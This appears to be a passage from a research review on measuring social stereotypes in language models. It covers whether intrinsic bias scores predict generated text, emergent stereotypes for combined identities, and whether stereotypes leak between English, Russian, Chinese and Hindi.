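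Few of the correlations were positive and statistically significant. ILPS's correlation with the sentiment of the generated text was 0.54 for gender, 0.30 for race and −0.58 for religion. For stereotypes, the researchers compared StereoSet with two ratings of the generated text and found no significant correlation. One reason was that the measures didn't match. When the researchers replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic and non-toxic ones, its correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender. Other attempts at matching helped much less, and only about a dozen of the models could generate text for this comparison, so that increase may be partly due to chance.

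Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They gave each model an occupation followed by "is" and recorded how likely the next word was to be male or female. Then they had it write about people in the same 40 occupations, in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and English exercises. They scored bias in three ways for each of the three kinds of text, and the nine rank correlations between the short test and the longer texts ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12. Bias scores on one kind of longer text didn't predict scores on the others either.

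The short test needs word probabilities, which were available for only seven models. With so few models, a rank correlation has to be close to 0.8 to be significant, so Lum and colleagues haven't ruled out the link. They do show that nobody should use the short test to choose a chatbot for writing children's stories.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, came to the opposite conclusion. They argue that earlier studies found no link because they mostly looked at masked models after further training and used different measures before and after that training. Their own study, done at Apple, used one measure throughout, which was how much more often a model picks an occupation as the answer when the sentence contains "he" than when it contains "she". In all four models, the bias in word probabilities across 40 occupations correlated at 0.94 or more with the bias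 in answers to prompts. For other kinds of bias, the correlations ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

These correlations are very high, but the two setups being compared are also very similar. The researchers give the model the same sentences both times and change only how they present the question and read off the answer. The correlation also reflects which occupations lean male or female, but doesn't measure how strongly they lean. In the larger of two Llama models, average bias fell from 22% to 10% under prompting, while the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same. These results don't really contradict those of Lum and colleagues, who mainly ranked models against one another and asked for a quite different kind of text.

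Two studies from 2026 again have differing results. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) propose a score for models that write text, based on the probability that the model continues a prompt with a given word, compared with a list of alternatives. For 399 words, the score correlated at 0.73 with pleasantness ratings from a chatbot version of Mistral, a stronger correlation than earlier measures of this kind had shown. However, most of the words have nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word's pleasantness is close to what the score already measures.

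In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight more recent models with Chilean surnames. When told to divide 100 points among schools or universities of differing prestige, the models gave the high-status ones more points for upper-class surnames than for common ones. The gap ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, which was too small to be statistically reliable, to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the same models scored otherwise identical applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. Gemini's gap was −0.01 points, and for five of the eight models the data ruled out an effect of more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

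Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the effect on decisions correlated at 0.20. This is weak evidence, because with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the effects were so close to zero that there was little to predict. The near-zero effects are more informative, but they come from a setting that left little room for stereotypes. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the instructions in the main test specified how to weigh them. A model asked to invent a character has no such evidence.

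Together, these studies suggest that a score predicts behaviour best when the behaviour closely resembles the test. None of them used SeT or the 16 traits, so it is still untested whether the 2022 scores predict a model's behaviour in use. BERT and RoBERTa would also be awkward models to test this on, because people mostly use them to classify text and rarely to write it.

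## Extending the method to combined identities, other languages and newer models

The 2022 survey covers single groups, such as "women" or "immigrants", but everyone belongs to several groups at once. Since the templates accept almost any group, Cao and colleagues also used them to score pairs such as "Asian teenager". They later used most of the same traits in Russian, Chinese and Hindi.

### Combined identities

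Intersectionality is the idea that people who belong to several groups can face treatment that people who belong to only one of those groups would not. The idea comes from Black feminism, and Kimberlé Crenshaw brought it into legal theory in 1989 to explain how American anti-discrimination law failed Black women.

Cao and colleagues paired 53 groups, leaving out impossible pairs ("teenage elderly person") and awkward ones ("doctor elderly person"). They scored the pairs with RoBERTa and SeT, the model and measure that together had agreed best with their survey.

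They first checked whether word order matters. Trait rankings for reversed pairs, such as "Asian teenager" and "teenage Asian person", agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.69 on average. A pair's ranking agreed less with the ranking for its first identity alone (0.43) or its second (0.46). So the combination affects the model's rankings more than the order does, but at a τ of 0.69, about 15% of trait comparisons still flip between two phrases with the same meaning.

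They then asked which part of a pair matters more. They counted one domain as dominating another if the pairs' average τ was at least 0.1 higher with the first than with the second. Age dominated gender, race, nationality, politics and socioeconomic status, while race and nationality dominated nothing. The authors also call politics dominant, but it dominated only three domains and was dominated by two. Some results barely met the threshold, with race trailing gender by 0.107 and socioeconomic status by 0.101.

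In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) had eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predict how Americans with given characteristics would answer survey questions. In 75–82% of cases, a model's error for a pair of characteristics resembled its error for one of them more than the sum of its errors for both. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78%, and it would have been about 40% if the model had combined the two perfectly and 84% if it had used only one. The models tended to drop race and religion, although these shape real opinions most, and they ranked party affiliation as the strongest influence. The results for race and party fit the 2022 study, but religion wasn't a dominated domain there. The comparison is also loose because survey opinions aren't stereotypes.

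### Emergent stereotypes

An emergent stereotype is a trait tied to a combined identity more strongly than to either identity alone. Cao and colleagues measured it as follows:

emergent score = S(pair, trait) − max { S(first group, trait), S(second group, trait) }

These are three of the highest scores in their list, with the score for the pair worked out from the other two numbers:

| Pair | Trait | Higher of the two parts | Pair | Emergent score |
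|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaican mechanic | trustworthy | −0.045 | 0.061 | 0.106 |
| Hispanic unemployed person | egotistic | −0.155 | −0.063 | 0.092 |
| Female Native American | dominant | 0.068 | 0.154 | 0.086 |

The Jamaican mechanic tops the list, but no well-known stereotype says that Jamaican mechanics are trustworthy. The authors found that it ranks so high because "mechanic" alone has a low score for "trustworthy", which almost any nationality raises to about average. Fourteen of their top 50 entries involve mechanics, whose scores for "trustworthy", "likable" or "sincere" rise when "mechanic" is combined with identities such as Black, Deaf, Amish or Republican. A search for the biggest rises among thousands of combinations will find many that are large simply because the starting score was low.

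The example of the Hispanic unemployed person has the same problem, though the authors list it among their good ones. The score for this group and "egotistic" is still below zero, so naming the group made the word harder to elicit than naming no group.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, raise another objection to rules of this kind. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, the model will place Muslim women a straight-line distance of 5 points from the starting point, further than either group alone, even though the two identities don't interact. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets in which identities never interacted. A rule that compares a pair with each of its parts separately flagged an average of about 66 of 738 pairs per dataset, while their method, which compares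 the pair with the sum of its parts, flagged an average of 0.09.

Their rule measures distance across many answers, while the 2022 score covers one trait at a time, but adding the scores of a pair's two parts matters there too. "Female" seems to score 0.047 for "dominant", because that is the higher of the two parts' scores for both female Black and female Indian people. Adding the 0.068 for "Native American" gives 0.115. The pair scores 0.154, and the difference of about 0.04 is less than half of its emergent score. Comparing with the sum would not remove the Jamaican mechanic example, however, because both parts have negative scores, so the sum is lower still and the rise looks even bigger.

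The emergent score also treats each adjective separately, whereas the scores for single groups subtract one end of a trait pair from the other. The top 50 therefore lists female Indian people as both "dominant" and "dominated". In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found such contradictions in nine newer model variants. For example, one version of Llama preferred girls to boys in sentences about being good at math and being bad at it. When the researchers ignored the opposite trait, 17–30% of the stereotypes they tested were contradictory in this way.

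Cao and colleagues compared their results with human data from a 2013 study, in which Ghavami and Peplau asked people about combinations of race and gender. Cao and colleagues sorted the traits from that study into the ABC dimensions to make an answer key. Of the associations their method detected, 83% were in the key (precision), and it detected 65% of those in the key (recall). The method does better than random guessing, which would give 72% precision and 50% recall, but the test was easy because random guessing already has such high precision.

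### Stereotype leakage

In the 2025 study, first released as a preprint in 2023, Cao and colleagues examined what they call stereotype leakage, in which stereotypes held in one language community appear in a model's behaviour in another language. They tested English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi, partly because these languages use different scripts.

The study covers 30 groups. Eighteen exist in all four countries. Ten of these, such as software engineers, were expected to have similar stereotypes in each country, and the other eight, such as immigrants, were expected to have different ones. The remaining 12 groups are each specific to one country, such as Texans, Shanghainese people and soldiers in the VDV, Russia's airborne forces.

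The survey resembled the 2022 one. People in the United States, Russia, China and India rated groups they knew, and 151 of the 286 participants passed the quality checks. Each group needed only five ratings, compared with 20 in 2022. The researchers also changed two trait pairs. They paired "religious" with "non-religious" and replaced "conventional–alternative" with "irrational–rational".

Each model needed a different score. The authors used SeT for mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and ILPS for mT5, Google's multilingual text-to-text model. For GPT-3.5, they wrote a prompt that casts the model as a writer preparing to write about a member of a group. The model must choose one of two traits as its theme, or "neither". The authors asked each question ten times and only paired traits that were both positive or both negative. A trait scores highly if the model tends to choose it.

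This suits a model that people use for writing, but choosing a theme doesn't imply believing a stereotype. A writer might choose "poor" for a story about migrant workers in order to criticise how others treat them.

### The regression

For each model and target language, Cao and colleagues fitted this equation:

model's score = α<sub>en</sub>H<sub>en</sub> + α<sub>ru</sub>H<sub>ru</sub> + α<sub>zh</sub>H<sub>zh</sub> + α<sub>hi</sub>H<sub>hi</sub> + βLM + C

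- The model's score is its association between one group and one trait in the target language. There are 30 groups and 32 traits.
- The four H terms are the survey ratings of the same group and trait in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi.
- Each α is the amount by which the model's score rises when that rating rises by one unit and everything else stays the same.
- LM is the score from a BERT model trained on the target language alone. It is there to account for what the multilingual model could have learned without other languages, and β is its weight.
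- C is a constant. The regression also allows for differences between traits.

If the target is Hindi, a positive α<sub>en</sub> means that the model's Hindi associations follow American ratings, even after allowing for the Indian ratings and the Hindi-only model. The authors treat a statistically significant effect as possible leakage.

| Model | Significant leaks | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Hindi to English, Hindi to Chinese, English to Hindi | 0.02, 0.06, 0.02 |
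| mT5 | Russian to Hindi, Chinese to Hindi | 0.02, 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | seven, including English to each of the other three | 0.02 for the largest |

Of 36 possible leaks, 12 were significant, far more than chance would normally produce. But the three scores have different ranges, so mBERT's 0.06 isn't necessarily a stronger leak than GPT-3.5's 0.02. The authors' conclusion that GPT-3.5 leaks most therefore holds only if "most" refers to the number of significant leaks.

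They also conclude that Hindi is the most affected language, and suggest this is because it has the least training data of the four. But Hindi received four leaks to English's three, and two of Hindi's four barely reached significance (p = 0.047 and 0.048), so this ranking could easily change.

### Whether anything leaked

The best test would be to train the same model with and without, say, English text and see whether its Hindi associations change. Cao and colleagues couldn't retrain GPT-3.5, so they relied on the single-language BERT models, which are weak substitutes. The Russian model is a "tiny" version of BERT and the Hindi model is a slimmed-down one, and neither has much in common with GPT-3.5. If the small Hindi model missed a stereotype that a large Hindi-only model would have learned, the regression may wrongly attribute that stereotype to another language.

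The small survey causes a similar problem. Suppose Americans and Indians share a stereotype, but the five Indian ratings happen not to show it. The American ratings will then help predict the model's Hindi output, even though no stereotype has leaked. People may also have picked up stereotypes from abroad themselves. About 39% of participants outside the United States said they sometimes consumed American media.

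The immigrant example is fairly persuasive. Chinese participants rated immigrants quite favourably, and the authors point out that many immigrants to China are highly qualified. American and Russian ratings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.74) but hardly matched the Chinese ones (0.10 and 0.16). Yet in Chinese, GPT-3.5 associated immigrants with traits such as "threatening" and "dishonest", in line with the American and Russian ratings. Another possible explanation is that Chinese writing about immigration to other countries contains the same stereotypes.

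VDV soldiers are a weaker example. None of the 34 accepted American participants chose them as a group they knew, but GPT-3.5 in English linked them to "confident", "competitive" and "threatening", as Russians do. The model could have learned these associations from English-language articles about the Russian army.

The authors acknowledge that the traits may also favour American stereotypes, because psychologists developed the ABC model in the United States and Germany. A list drawn up in India might include traits about caste or family that these pairs miss.

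More recently, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B for shared mechanisms that leakage might depend on. They identified internal features (patterns of activity) that respond to stereotyped answers, switched them off one at a time, and measured the change in a bias score in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6–18% of the features had a consistent effect across the three languages. This makes it less likely that models have a single store of stereotypes for all languages, though leakage could still occur through features that affect two languages to different degrees.

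Stepanova and colleagues compared the same stereotypes in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Language explained about 6% of the variation in how strongly models showed them, and the type of stereotype about 10%. For many models, stereotypes about people from particular regions were weaker outside English, while gender stereotypes hardly differed. The similarity in gender stereotypes could come from leakage between languages or from similar stereotypes in the four societies.

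### Whether the traits suit chat models

OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 long ago, and the other two models in the leakage study are even older. The 16 trait pairs may therefore not describe what later chat models express.

In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) had language models generate the traits. They prompted GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 for 50 characteristics that most Americans associate with each of 87 groups, and sorted the answers into 14 dimensions. The 14 dimensions covered 88–94% of the answers, whereas warmth and competence alone covered 54–63%.

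The results give the ABC model some support, because political and religious beliefs made up 7–10% of the answers and social status 6–9%. But ability, which the 16 trait pairs leave out, was the most common dimension for both GPT-3.5 (21%) and Mixtral (18%). It was also the most common dimension in earlier human data, so the gap existed before chat models. The pairs also leave out emotions, appearance and health.

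Nicolas and Caliskan also found that the two chatbots gave mostly positive answers, while a version of Llama 3 without chat training was neutral on average. They suspect safety training made the chatbots more positive. The leakage study partly avoids this problem because its prompt never makes GPT-3.5 choose between a positive trait and a negative one. Nicolas and Caliskan worked only in English and asked about American stereotypes, so their results can't show whether stereotypes leak from one language to another.

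Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, instead studied what a model associates with the person writing to it. They had three small open models write about 275,000 messages each from imaginary users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was meant to be warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The classifiers were right about 75–90% of the time. When the researchers asked the models directly for their impression of the user, the models nearly always gave positive answers, so their accuracy was close to chance.

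In 2,000 real conversations, users whom the classifiers marked as warmer and more competent received better answers, as rated by a larger model, while those marked as less competent received more hedged answers. The impression may not have caused these differences, since a confused question is harder to answer well. The classifiers also gave lower scores to African American Language than to mainstream white English, even when the content was the same. This gap was much larger for competence than for warmth.

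These results are compatible with leakage but complicate its measurement. Deas and McKeown found different associations for two varieties of English, whereas the leakage study treats each language as a single community. Their results also suggest that asking a chatbot directly is a poor way to find its associations, which supports using indirect prompts like the one about story themes.

### A newer comparison of languages

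For *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) collected 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German that contained stereotypes about gender, race or religion. Six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, each chose ten times between a stereotyped version of a sentence and its opposite. The score is 0 if a model splits its choices evenly and 1 if it always makes the same choice.

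The average was 0.250 for English, 0.284 for French, 0.315 for Spanish and 0.319 for German. These differences fit StereoTales' finding that stereotypes vary by language, but the posts differed too, so the language itself may not be the cause. Religion scored highest in every language and for every model.

The score also ignores direction, so a model that always rejects the stereotype gets a 1, just like one that always accepts it. Choosing by coin toss ten times would give a score of 0.246 on average, and the three commercial models mostly scored below that. This may be because Sun balanced the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first one would split its choices evenly and look unbiased.

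Sun's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict leakage, which is about whose stereotypes a model reproduces. They are more relevant to how the leakage study groups people. Australian posts scored 0.279 and Canadian ones 0.220, while Mexican posts scored 0.329 and Spanish ones 0.301. The posts came from different communities and covered different topics, so nationality may not explain the gaps. But the gaps are a reason for caution about the leakage study, which uses only Americans to represent everyone who writes in English.
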